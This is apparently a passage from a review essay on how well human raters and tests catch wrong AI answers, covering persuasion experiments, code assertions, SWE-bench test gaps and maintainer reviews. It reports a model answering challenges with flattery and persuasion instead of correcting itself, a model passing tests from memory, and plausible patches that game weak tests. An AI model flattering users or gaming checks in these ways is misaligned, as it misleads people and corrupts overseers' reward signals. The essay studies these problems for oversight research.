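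Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. An explanation therefore lowers m but raises f, so it may not improve discrimination, while sources lower both. Participants could not tell the difference in usefulness between the two. Either feature made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

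Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation misled fewer people than wrong answers with no explanation. This finding is less secure than the others because the contradictions occurred naturally, in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, and something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that stronger models' wrong answers tend to be more consistent, so such contradictions are likely to become rarer as models improve.

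Sources help only if they exist, support the model's claims and are read by the rater. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate citations and unsupported statements, and another study in which people rarely clicked the links. Access to the source itself also matters. The model-written support that served people badly in *To Believe or Not To Believe* is closer to another explanation than to a source. Some questions have no source to link to. A page reference can settle the date of a treaty, but a rater can judge a new proof or a plan for a large program only by following the reasoning.

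### Time, money and arguing back

Giving raters more time helps only if they use it. Jones and colleagues allowed five minutes for each conversation, but participants in Experiment 1 used little more than one minute. Time pressure can make things worse, as in the pathology experiment, but it is not the main reason raters accept wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues summarise experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate and more confident. Neither time pressure nor incentives removed the effect.

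Marcoccia and colleagues tested incentives by paying 10 cents for a correct answer, deducting 10 cents for a wrong one and paying nothing for "I don't know". Answering is then worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. In their first experiment with these payments, people who could consult the model declined 2% of questions and got 17% right. That works out to a loss of about 6 cents a question, so they would have done better to decline them all. People without the model declined 21%, got 33% right and lost about 1 cent a question.

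The money did make some difference. When people were paid for accuracy, they consulted the model on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got 17% of their answers right instead of 10%. In a later experiment, the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, and the share of questions that people with the model chose not to answer rose from 2% to 8%. But the model was nearly always wrong, so using it less was almost bound to raise people's accuracy. They may have become no better at telling good advice from bad, which could explain why a bonus did so little in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

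A suspicious rater can also argue back. In the conversations collected by Jones and colleagues, AI advocates explicitly abandoned their position in 8% of the cases where it was false and in only one of 1,467 where it was true, so a retraction almost always meant that the original claim was wrong. But almost half of the retractions came from a single question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The false answer was that it reaches half of its day-ten size on day five. Working backwards from day ten shows that the right answer is day nine. Few false claims are so easy to expose, and 11 of the 30 questions produced no retractions.

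Newer models may also retract their answers less often when challenged. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, although the team had already dropped the questions that caused most of the retractions. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff challenged AI answers they believed were wrong. The model responded with persuasion, including flattery, instead of a correction, and the more they objected, the more persuasion it used.

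### The rater's own answer

Raters often have an answer of their own in mind. When people take advice from other people, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI's recommendations moved people's beliefs, but people still gave weight to their first judgement even though the AI was often more accurate. Overconfidence may both make that judgement too firm and lead people to give it too much weight when the advice arrives. Holding to a first judgement helps protect raters from the AI's errors, but it also makes them less likely to accept its correct answers.

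An ideal rater would resist only false claims. The truth advantage measures how close people come to this. It is how much more often an arguer persuades them when defending the true side than when defending the false one. Jones and colleagues estimated it from 677 disagreements in which people could not tell from the model's record whether its current answer was true. The model won 81% of these when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The advantage was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer beforehand and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

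Nearly all of the difference came from people who had been right at the start. The model's estimated chance of talking them into the wrong answer was 82% when they were 50% confident and 60% when they were 90% confident. For people who had been wrong, the chance of talking them into the right answer was 83% at 50% confidence and 77% at 90%. So confidence helped people keep right answers more than wrong ones. But people were confident about few of the questions, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

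These figures make it possible to work out roughly what happens to a rater's verdicts when a model argues its case. Take a question with two options. Let p be the chance that the rater would get it right alone, and assume that this chance is the same whether or not the model is right. The rater approves the model's answer if it matches their own. If it doesn't, they come round to it with probability s_T when it is true and s_F when it is false. A wrong answer is then approved by everyone who had already made the same mistake, plus a share s_F of everyone else:

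$$f = (1-p) + p\,s_F$$

Correct answers get approval at a rate of p + (1 − p)s_T, and subtracting f gives

$$\text{discrimination} = (2p-1) + (1-p)\,s_T - p\,s_F$$

For confident people, s_T was about 0.77 and s_F about 0.60. The table compares raters who hear the model's argument with raters who see only its answer and check it against their own.

| Right alone (p) | Hears the argument | Correct answers approved | False acceptance (f) | Discrimination |
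|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | No | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | No | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

A rater who was right 55% of the time alone, like the confident participants, gets almost no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after hearing the argument, and f rises from 0.45 to 0.78. The loss is much greater for a rater who would have been right 90% of the time alone. The row for that rater is probably too pessimistic, because the persuasion rates come from questions that people found hard, and someone who knows a subject well should be harder to persuade.

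Answering first is evidently not enough to keep raters from accepting wrong answers, since everyone in these experiments had answered before the conversation began. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the human's and the AI's answers independently and then combining them, instead of letting the human decide after seeing the AI's advice. The table suggests that this would help most where raters know a lot, because a rater who is guessing adds no information.

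### Whether people are gullible

Many psychologists would disagree that people are easily fooled. Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans evolved to be careful about what they accept from others. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it and keep track of who has been reliable, which is why most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

Several results support Mercier. Few confident people changed their minds after a bare hint. Most people who were sure of their own answer kept it if they had seen the adviser fail four times. People were also good at resisting false claims from other humans. On the last question of Experiment 4, human advocates won 65% of the time when defending the truth and 33% when defending a falsehood. The difference was largest when advocates had to argue against their own beliefs. They then won 74% of the time if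 the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. Most people seem to be poor at arguing for something they think is untrue, which helps their listeners.

Language models have less of this weakness. GPT-5 won 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones, but the difference could be due to chance. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

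Mercier's account can explain these failures. People can check a claim against their beliefs only if they have relevant beliefs, and the truth advantage vanished among people who were unsure of their answer. Keeping track of reliability requires finding out who was right, and people did not adjust without feedback. So people may well be as careful as Mercier holds and still approve most of what a model tells them on unfamiliar subjects. Raters of advanced AI systems will often have to judge answers on such subjects.

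Jones and colleagues point out that the remaining advantage of true answers may arise simply because a model argues better for the answer it would have given unprompted, which on their questions was usually the true one. In training, the wrong answers that matter most are the ones a model gives unprompted, and there the same skill would make the error more convincing.

### What depends on the domain and what depends on the rater

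Developers can reduce the effect of differences between raters by averaging the judgments of many raters. But differences between domains affect most raters in the same direction, so the reward model learns them as systematic errors.

Some people are harder to mislead than others. Jones and colleagues found that participants who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation of the trait. In Wang's study, differences between people affected credibility more than anything in ChatGPT's wording did. Younger people, those who already knew ChatGPT and those who accepted the scientific consensus on climate found its answers more credible. Averaging removes such differences only if the raters are varied. If a company recruits mostly young people who use chatbots every day, the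 reward will reflect their shared trust in chatbots.

The domain affects how likely a rater is to know the answer already, whether there is a source to check, how soon mistakes become apparent, and whether a false claim leads to an obvious contradiction. Errors in arithmetic often lead to contradictions, and claims about history can often be checked against documents, but a rater may have neither kind of check on a forecast until after rating it.

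The value of a rater's expertise depends on the question. Participants who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers in those subjects, but they were no harder to persuade. Hiring experts can still help, because a rater who starts with more right answers shares fewer mistakes with the model. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence of how experts such as physicists would judge answers in their own field.

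## Studies that compare several kinds of question

An experiment that puts several kinds of question to the same sort of people avoids most of the problems of comparing separate studies. Few researchers have run one. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate across several kinds of task, but they used AI judges instead of people.

### Trivia, invented answers and forecasts

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an online quiz with 1,242 American participants. Of these, 888 answered ten two-option questions, and the other 354 acted as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, some discussed each question with a human persuader, and some discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader, human or AI, received a random, secret instruction to argue for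 the right answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee.

The questions came in equal numbers from three sets. The trivia set asked true-or-false questions, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Each question in the "illusion" set offered a real answer and, usually, an invented one. One asked whether Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong" was the first person on the Moon. The forecasting set asked about events two weeks away, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would be higher than it was that day.

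A quiz taker who picks the adviser's answer has in effect approved it. People approved Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. For paid human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. The approval rate for wrong answers, f, was thus 0.46 with Claude and 0.35 with human persuaders. Discrimination, the gap between the two approval rates, was 0.43 with Claude and 0.50 with human persuaders. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger for wrong answers, where it misled people (10.3 percentage points), than for right ones (3.5 points).

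Liu and colleagues also report these averages without the forecasting questions. Because each quiz drew about equally on the three sets, subtraction gives rough figures for forecasting. The approval rate for Claude's wrong answers was 45.7% over all the questions and 40.0% over trivia and illusions, so it must have been about 57% for forecasts (3 × 45.7 − 2 × 40.0). The same method works for the twelve questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers got right, because the team left those out in another check.

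| Questions | Right when working alone | Approved Claude's right answers | Approved Claude's wrong answers | Approved a person's right answers | Approved a person's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 70% | 89% | 46% | 85% | 35% |
| Trivia and illusions | about 80% | 94% | 40% | 90% | 28% |
| Forecasts | about 52% | about 78% | about 57% | about 76% | about 50% |
| Twelve easiest | over 90% | about 100% | about 30% | about 94% | about 17% |
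| Other 42 | about 63% | 85% | 50% | 83% | 41% |

People were clearly worse at judging arguments about forecasts than arguments in the other two sets. With Claude as adviser, discrimination was about 0.21 for forecasts and 0.54 for the others.

Discrimination on forecasts is probably even lower. Nobody knew the right answers during the quiz, so the approval rates count an answer as right if it followed the trend of the previous two weeks. That trend held for 14 of the 18 questions. If people were no better at resisting Claude when the trend was about to break, discrimination measured against the actual outcomes would be about 0.12.

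Solo quiz takers got about 80% of the trivia and illusion questions right but did little better than a coin toss on the forecasts. They may have been easier to mislead about the future because they had no answer of their own to defend, so the result doesn't show that forecasting is a special domain. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern within their questions, where the truth advantage almost disappeared among people who were unsure.

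The last two rows of the table support this reading. Discrimination was about 0.70 for the twelve easiest questions and 0.35 for the other 42, a difference as large as the one between forecasts and everything else. Even on the easiest questions, people approved about 30% of Claude's false answers, although fewer than 10% chose those answers when working alone. Some people evidently know a fact but don't stick to it for a whole conversation.

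Claude's manner is a likelier explanation than question difficulty for why it persuaded more people than the human persuaders did. Claude hedged less and used more words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and the team estimated that such emphatic words accounted for part of its advantage. In a statistical model of the 42 harder questions, its lead did not change reliably with how many people answered a question correctly on their own.

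Mixing question types in one quiz also has the drawback that one type may affect how people answer another. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that. People became more resistant to its false claims but stayed just as willing to accept its true ones, even though they weren't given the correct answers until the end. Jones and colleagues saw no such learning without feedback, perhaps because their participants had only five conversations with the model. Someone who catches Claude lying about the Moon landing may then distrust its forecasts, so a quiz made up only of forecasts might have produced an f higher than 0.57.

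In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories, and replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3. False arguments lowered accuracy by 17.5 points compared with working alone, against 15.1 points in the first experiment. Caring more about a subject gave people no obvious protection, since they presumably care more about their savings than about air quality in Los Angeles two weeks ahead. The model and the questions changed together, so the comparison can't show which of the new subjects was riskier.

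### Exam questions and short trivia

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Two groups judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, one group reading explanations by GPT-3.5 and the other by Google's PaLM 2. A third group judged GPT-4o's short answers to trivia questions on topics such as sport and geography.

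The kind of question made almost no difference to how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. Their area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.59 and 0.60 for the exam questions and 0.59 for the trivia. The models' own confidence separated them much better, at 0.75 for both sets of exam answers and 0.78 for the trivia. For the exam questions, this confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, and for the trivia it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Each model's confidence therefore contained useful information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but its standard explanations conveyed little of this to the reader.

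People's misplaced confidence did vary with the kind of question. Calibration error was 0.26 and 0.29 for the exam questions and 0.17 for the trivia. This fits the earlier point that a gap can change while discrimination stays the same, but the difference could also come from the model, since GPT-4o may have written different explanations from the other two.

The equal scores don't prove that subject is unimportant, partly because the participants knew little about any of the exam subjects. When they later answered the questions themselves, 82% of their answers matched the model's. When their answers differed, they were right 33% of the time, and the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. The median participant expected to get between 30% and 45% right in each subject, with high-school physics lowest and high-school world history highest. People who rated themselves above 50%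 in a subject did not judge GPT-3.5's answers reliably better (0.60 against 0.58). With specialists, the scores for physics and history might have differed.

The other reason is that the team spread its questions evenly across the models' confidence levels, which removed much of the natural difference in difficulty. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a broad sample of the trivia but only 63% of the questions that participants saw. The equal scores therefore come closer to comparing the two domains at matched difficulty than to comparing them as users encounter them. The kind of question hardly mattered when difficulty was matched and raters mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers.

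### Five tasks and a common scale of difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison of tasks, but also the most dated. The researchers tested 32 models on five tasks, then asked people, most of them non-experts, to mark a sample of the answers as correct, incorrect or not really an answer, or to say they were unsure.

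To compare the tasks, the team scored every question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. They based the scores on a separate survey and on simple features of each question, such as the number of letters in an anagram.

| Task | Example | What a rater needs in order to check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24427 + 7120 | Patience to redo the sum |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | A comparison of the letters, and knowledge of the word |
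| Geography | The largest city within 98 km of Altea | A map and population figures |
| Science | Multiple choice, from basic to graduate level | Knowledge of the subject |
| Data transformation | List a patient's prescribed drugs alphabetically | A careful comparison with the original text |

Zhou and colleagues found that people rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or a wider range of anagrams. In the other three tasks, they found no range of difficulty in which both the models and the people checking them were reliable. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that volunteers typically judged 10% to 40% of wrong answers to be correct.

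Raters did well on anagrams because an anagram is much easier to check than to solve. On the common scale, about half of people would fail to solve "ngiotuq", but anyone shown the answer "quoting" can confirm it in seconds. A geography question of the same difficulty has no such quick check. The results for data transformation are more surprising, since the rater often has everything needed for the check on the page. But the input and the output can each run to hundreds of characters, and nothing in the output shows that a drug has been left out. Access to the source, which helped raters in other experiments, seems to help less when they have to compare two long texts line by line.

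Within each task, models gave more wrong answers to harder questions, but the people checking the answers did not reject more of them. If raters approve 70% of answers at every level of difficulty, and accuracy falls from 80% on easy questions to 30% on hard ones, the approval gap goes from −10 to +40 percentage points. People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not become suspicious enough of the answers.

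Every model in the study dates from 2023 or earlier, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or extended reasoning, so their figures are best read as a record of earlier models. They reported that older, untuned models often failed to give any usable answer, which was easy to notice, while models tuned to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers instead. In a companion document, they collected dozens of similar failures from 2024 models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the problem continued but not how common it was.

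Later models have probably changed the comparison most for tasks that are easy for people to check. A model that can run a calculator should rarely get a sum wrong, and a few lines of code can check whether an anagram uses the right letters. Human supervision is therefore now least needed on the tasks where people were good at it. The remaining errors are more like those Axios described in May 2026, such as mistakes in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries.

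### Newer data on preferences

A large collection of human preferences with a reliable answer key for every subject would allow a much better comparison. The newest large collection lacks such a key. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven domains, including mathematics, code, law and humour. They used judgements that people had already made, such as which answer a user accepted on a mathematics forum or which jokes readers voted for.

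The team then tried to predict the judgements in three steps. They first used checks that a program can run, such as how many failing tests a code change repairs. Next they added criteria that can be put into words, such as whether a scientific paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, and had a language model apply them. Finally they trained a model directly on the texts and judgements, so that it could also pick up preferences nobody had described. The improvement at the second step measures how much of people's preference can be described but not checked by a program, and the improvement at the third measures how much the descriptions leave out.

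Criteria that could be described accounted for at least 85% of the predictable part of people's preferences in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The votes of large communities were harder to describe than the choices of editors and prize juries, and the part left undescribed tended to grow with the number of judges.

This ranks domains by how much of human preference a developer could write down as rules, not by how often people prefer a wrong answer. For example, a forum user might vote for a false proof because it is short and clear, and both reasons are easy to describe. The results do show that preference is not a pure measure of correctness even in mathematics, where up to 26% of it remained undescribed on some tasks. Human annotators linked the undescribed part to novelty, surprise and clear writing, all of which a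 wrong proof can have.

Newer studies with an answer key tend to cover only one subject. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), for example, had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 mathematics questions, mainly to test whether language models could stand in for human raters.

### Domain or difficulty

The only ordering that recurs across these experiments is that people judge answers better when they already know the answer or can check it easily. The comparison of trivia with forecasts supports the effect of knowledge, as do the results of Jones and colleagues on confidence. Evidence that easy checking helps comes mainly from anagrams and short sums. More specific rankings have weaker support, since only Liu and colleagues found that people judge forecasts worst, and only Zhou and colleagues found that anagrams are among the kinds they judge best. These experiments don't establish whether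 the same raters judge history better than medicine, or medicine better than code.

Difficulty within a domain seems to matter at least as much as the domain itself. In the quiz, easy and hard questions differed as much as forecasts and non-forecasts did, and difficulty probably explains part of the effect of forecasting. But the share of people who would fail to answer a question can't be the whole explanation. If it were, approval would have been no safer a guide to correctness for anagrams than for geography. The difficulty that matters to a rater is how hard the given answer is to check.

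Checking an answer can be much easier than solving the problem, as with an anagram, or nearly as hard, as with a question about the largest city near Altea. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. How hard checking is relative to solving can also vary within a domain. A rater can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but checking a long proof means following every step. An average false acceptance rate for "mathematics" would combine the two, and would change whenever a developer changed the mix of questions, even if the raters' skill stayed the same.

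## Code: running it against reading it

Code should be one of the safest domains if safety depends on how easily an answer can be checked. A long program is hard to read, but developers can run it against tests in seconds, even if they don't understand it, and use the result as a verifiable reward.

However, running a program shows whether it is correct only if someone picks inputs that would expose errors and knows what the outputs should be. Scientists often write programs to find out something they don't yet know, so they may have no expected result to check against. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a programming task they had done with an AI tool. Of these accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their checking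 was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but not reliably with how they had checked.

### What programmers miss when they read

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions that language models had written about the results of short functions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition that should be true at that point, and the program stops with an error if it is false. Some researchers hope that developers can review a few assertions instead of a whole program, which would work only if they can tell right assertions from wrong ones.

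One of the functions takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. With the variables renamed, its wrong assertion reads:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

This assertion goes through list `a`, keeps every element that is also in `b`, and compares what it has kept with the function's result. The last condition counts how often an element occurs in the result, not in `a`, so it doesn't remove duplicates, although it looks as if it does. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion compares that with [1, 1] and wrongly reports an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function recognised that it was right. Running the code once on a list with a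 repeated element would have exposed the mistake.

Over all 26 functions, the programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the wrong ones. The false acceptance rate f was 0.51, the false rejection rate m was 0.26 and discrimination was 0.23. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether the programmer had judged it correctly or not. Half of the assertions were wrong, so rarity doesn't explain why the programmers missed errors. Kaufman and colleagues left out trivial assertions, so these rates apply to mistakes that look reasonable.

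Most of the assertions came with a plain English comment explaining what they checked. Comments made no reliable difference to accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions seem to have lowered accuracy. Programmers who read them judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% for those who saw no comment, yet they were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). The increase in confidence is statistically reliable, but the loss of accuracy is reliable only in comparison with exact comments.

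Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that would make it fail. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a mistake and used the example to confirm it. Someone who reads a plausible line and suspects nothing may therefore never look for the input that breaks it, whereas a test suite runs its inputs whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. Programmers in the main experiment also took longer to correctly reject a wrong assertion (123 seconds on average) than to accept one (97 seconds). Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted how well they did.

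Reading is even less reliable when the code is complex. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a set of code changes and accept or reject a proposed revision, a small edit written in reply to a reviewer's comment. They varied how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Because the researchers controlled the complexity themselves, this result is better evidence than any comparison between different tasks that people accept more wrong answers when checking is harder.

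The label had no statistically supported effect, which is surprising given what reviewers say about how they treat AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or send back. Of these practitioners, 61.1% reported wanting more evidence for a pull request written by an AI. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI's pull request and 19.4% a person's. Reviewers may be less careful than they intend to be, or they may take extra care only with changes larger than a one-click revision. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the changes had passed automatic tests. But asking for an explanation may do little to catch errors if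 explanations help as little here as they did with assertions.

Earlier studies also found that people miss errors when they read code or advice about it. Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University found that participants reading ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2024 that critic models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. Chatbots at that time mostly produced code that nobody had run. Coding agents now write tests, run their programs and revise them until the tests pass. This removes many of the errors that a quick run would reveal, so the errors left for human reviewers have already survived some testing.

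### What a passing test leaves open

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible patches from correct ones, which benchmark scores often merge. A patch, meaning a change to existing code, is plausible if it passes a particular set of tests. It is correct if the patched software does what it is supposed to do on every input, including those that no test tries. A test can also specify the wrong expected output.

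Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. The patch must pass hidden tests, mostly written by the people who originally fixed the problem.

One task involves Django, a framework for building websites. The patch had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original fix converts the password to text first, because a password stored as a number, such as 12345, would otherwise cause an error. The hidden test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

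Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for such holes systematically. They had language models write tests for code that the original tests never reached. They also had models write deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and then add tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

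That 19.8% is the share of passing patches that were wrong. The false acceptance rate, f, is higher. On average the agents passed about 74% of tasks under the original tests and 59% under the stronger ones. If the stronger tests are right, about 41 of every 100 attempts were wrong and the original tests passed about 15 of those, so f is about 0.36. For the top agent, the same calculation gives 0.44. Programmers reading assertions had an f of 0.51. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the advantage of these tests over human reading is smaller than one might expect.

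The true rate could be lower, because tests written by language models may reject some valid solutions. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening tests that were tied too closely to the original fix. The true rate could also be higher, because the stronger tests also cover only a sample of possible inputs. An earlier audit of three systems, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

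Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that its o3 model often failed. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch that solved the problem under any other name would fail. In another, the tests covered three separate problems, but the description mentioned only one. Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, 59.4% is not typical of the benchmark, but the faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of all 500.

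A model can also pass tests from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled from Django's release notes a parameter name that the hidden tests required. If the tests were used as a reward, this would be rewarded as solving the problem.

Gaps in tests do more damage when a system uses the same tests to search for a solution. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers met this problem long before language models, with programs that repaired bugs by trying many changes and keeping one that passed. Long and Rinard studied two such programs and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the programs searched a wider range of changes but stopped at an early patch that passed, they found fewer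 correct repairs. In another early system, the software being repaired was an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the tests ran on that same interpreter, so a bad repair could interfere with its own testing. Wu and colleagues recommend recording which tests influenced the choice of a patch and which ones the system never saw. In training, a model's pass rate on the tests used to reward it will therefore tend to overstate how often its code is correct.

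### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Maintainers look for more than code that works. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They could not run their usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests.

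To see how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them on this second review. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

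These two differences imply that, on average, the tests passed about 58% of the models' attempts and the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. The maintainers' reviews of 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, supported this assumption, since the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem.

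The adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with m set to 0.32 and f set to zero. This assumes that every refusal of a human patch was a mistake and that maintainers never accept a bad patch. On these assumptions, about 58% of the AI patches that passed the tests were good enough to merge. If maintainers accepted 10% of the bad ones, the figure would be about 51%. The human patches may also have had an advantage, because maintainers could have recognised code that was already in their project.

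The choice of reviewer matters too. The adjusted difference was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, which had a single reviewer. The adjusted difference hardly changed when METR also counted a patch as a success if a maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so the maintainers were not objecting only to minor problems.

The tests were wrong about only some of the patches the maintainers refused, those that had bugs or broke other code. Maintainers refused others for wordy code or a style that did not fit the project, which the tests were never meant to detect. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, released a few months apart, the merge rate barely rose, but many of the failures shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality alone. One possible explanation is that models improve fastest at whatever developers can check automatically, though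 METR did not test this.

METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from 2025, suggests what such patches lack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of attempts at 18 tasks from two large projects, but none of the 15 patches that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, yet one of these got the main function wrong, three had poor documentation, and all four included too few tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

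Maintainers merge far more AI-written changes in everyday work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source projects had accepted 83.8% of the agent-written pull requests it studied. The models in METR's review had one attempt and could not respond to criticism, while developers in real projects choose what to give an agent and can revise its work before merging. But an acceptance rate measures only approval, so without a separate check of the code we can't tell how many of the merged changes were wrong.

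### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The gap should be smallest for behaviour that thorough tests cover, as long as the right outputs are known and the model can neither see nor alter the tests. For example, when developers rewrite a program without changing what it does, the old version supplies the right output for any input, so they can compare the two versions on as many inputs as they like. Yet in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers' extra reluctance to accept AI-written changes was greatest for this kind of work. They may have been worried about how the new code was organised, which comparing outputs does not test.

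The gap between approval and correctness is larger for untested cases, even in programs that pass all their tests. The Django patches failed on an input that nobody had tried, and a reviewer who knew the patches had passed their tests would have had little reason to look for it. More tests reduce the problem, but someone has to think of the cases and work out the right answers.

Security is harder to test because an attacker looks for inputs that the programmer did not foresee. A login page can work for every honest user and still let an intruder in. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The participants wrote code rather than rating it, so the experiment doesn't provide a false acceptance rate, but it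 suggests that ordinary raters would also approve insecure programs.

Running code often produces no output that shows how maintainable it is, meaning how easily people can change it later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, gives an example in which a model had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

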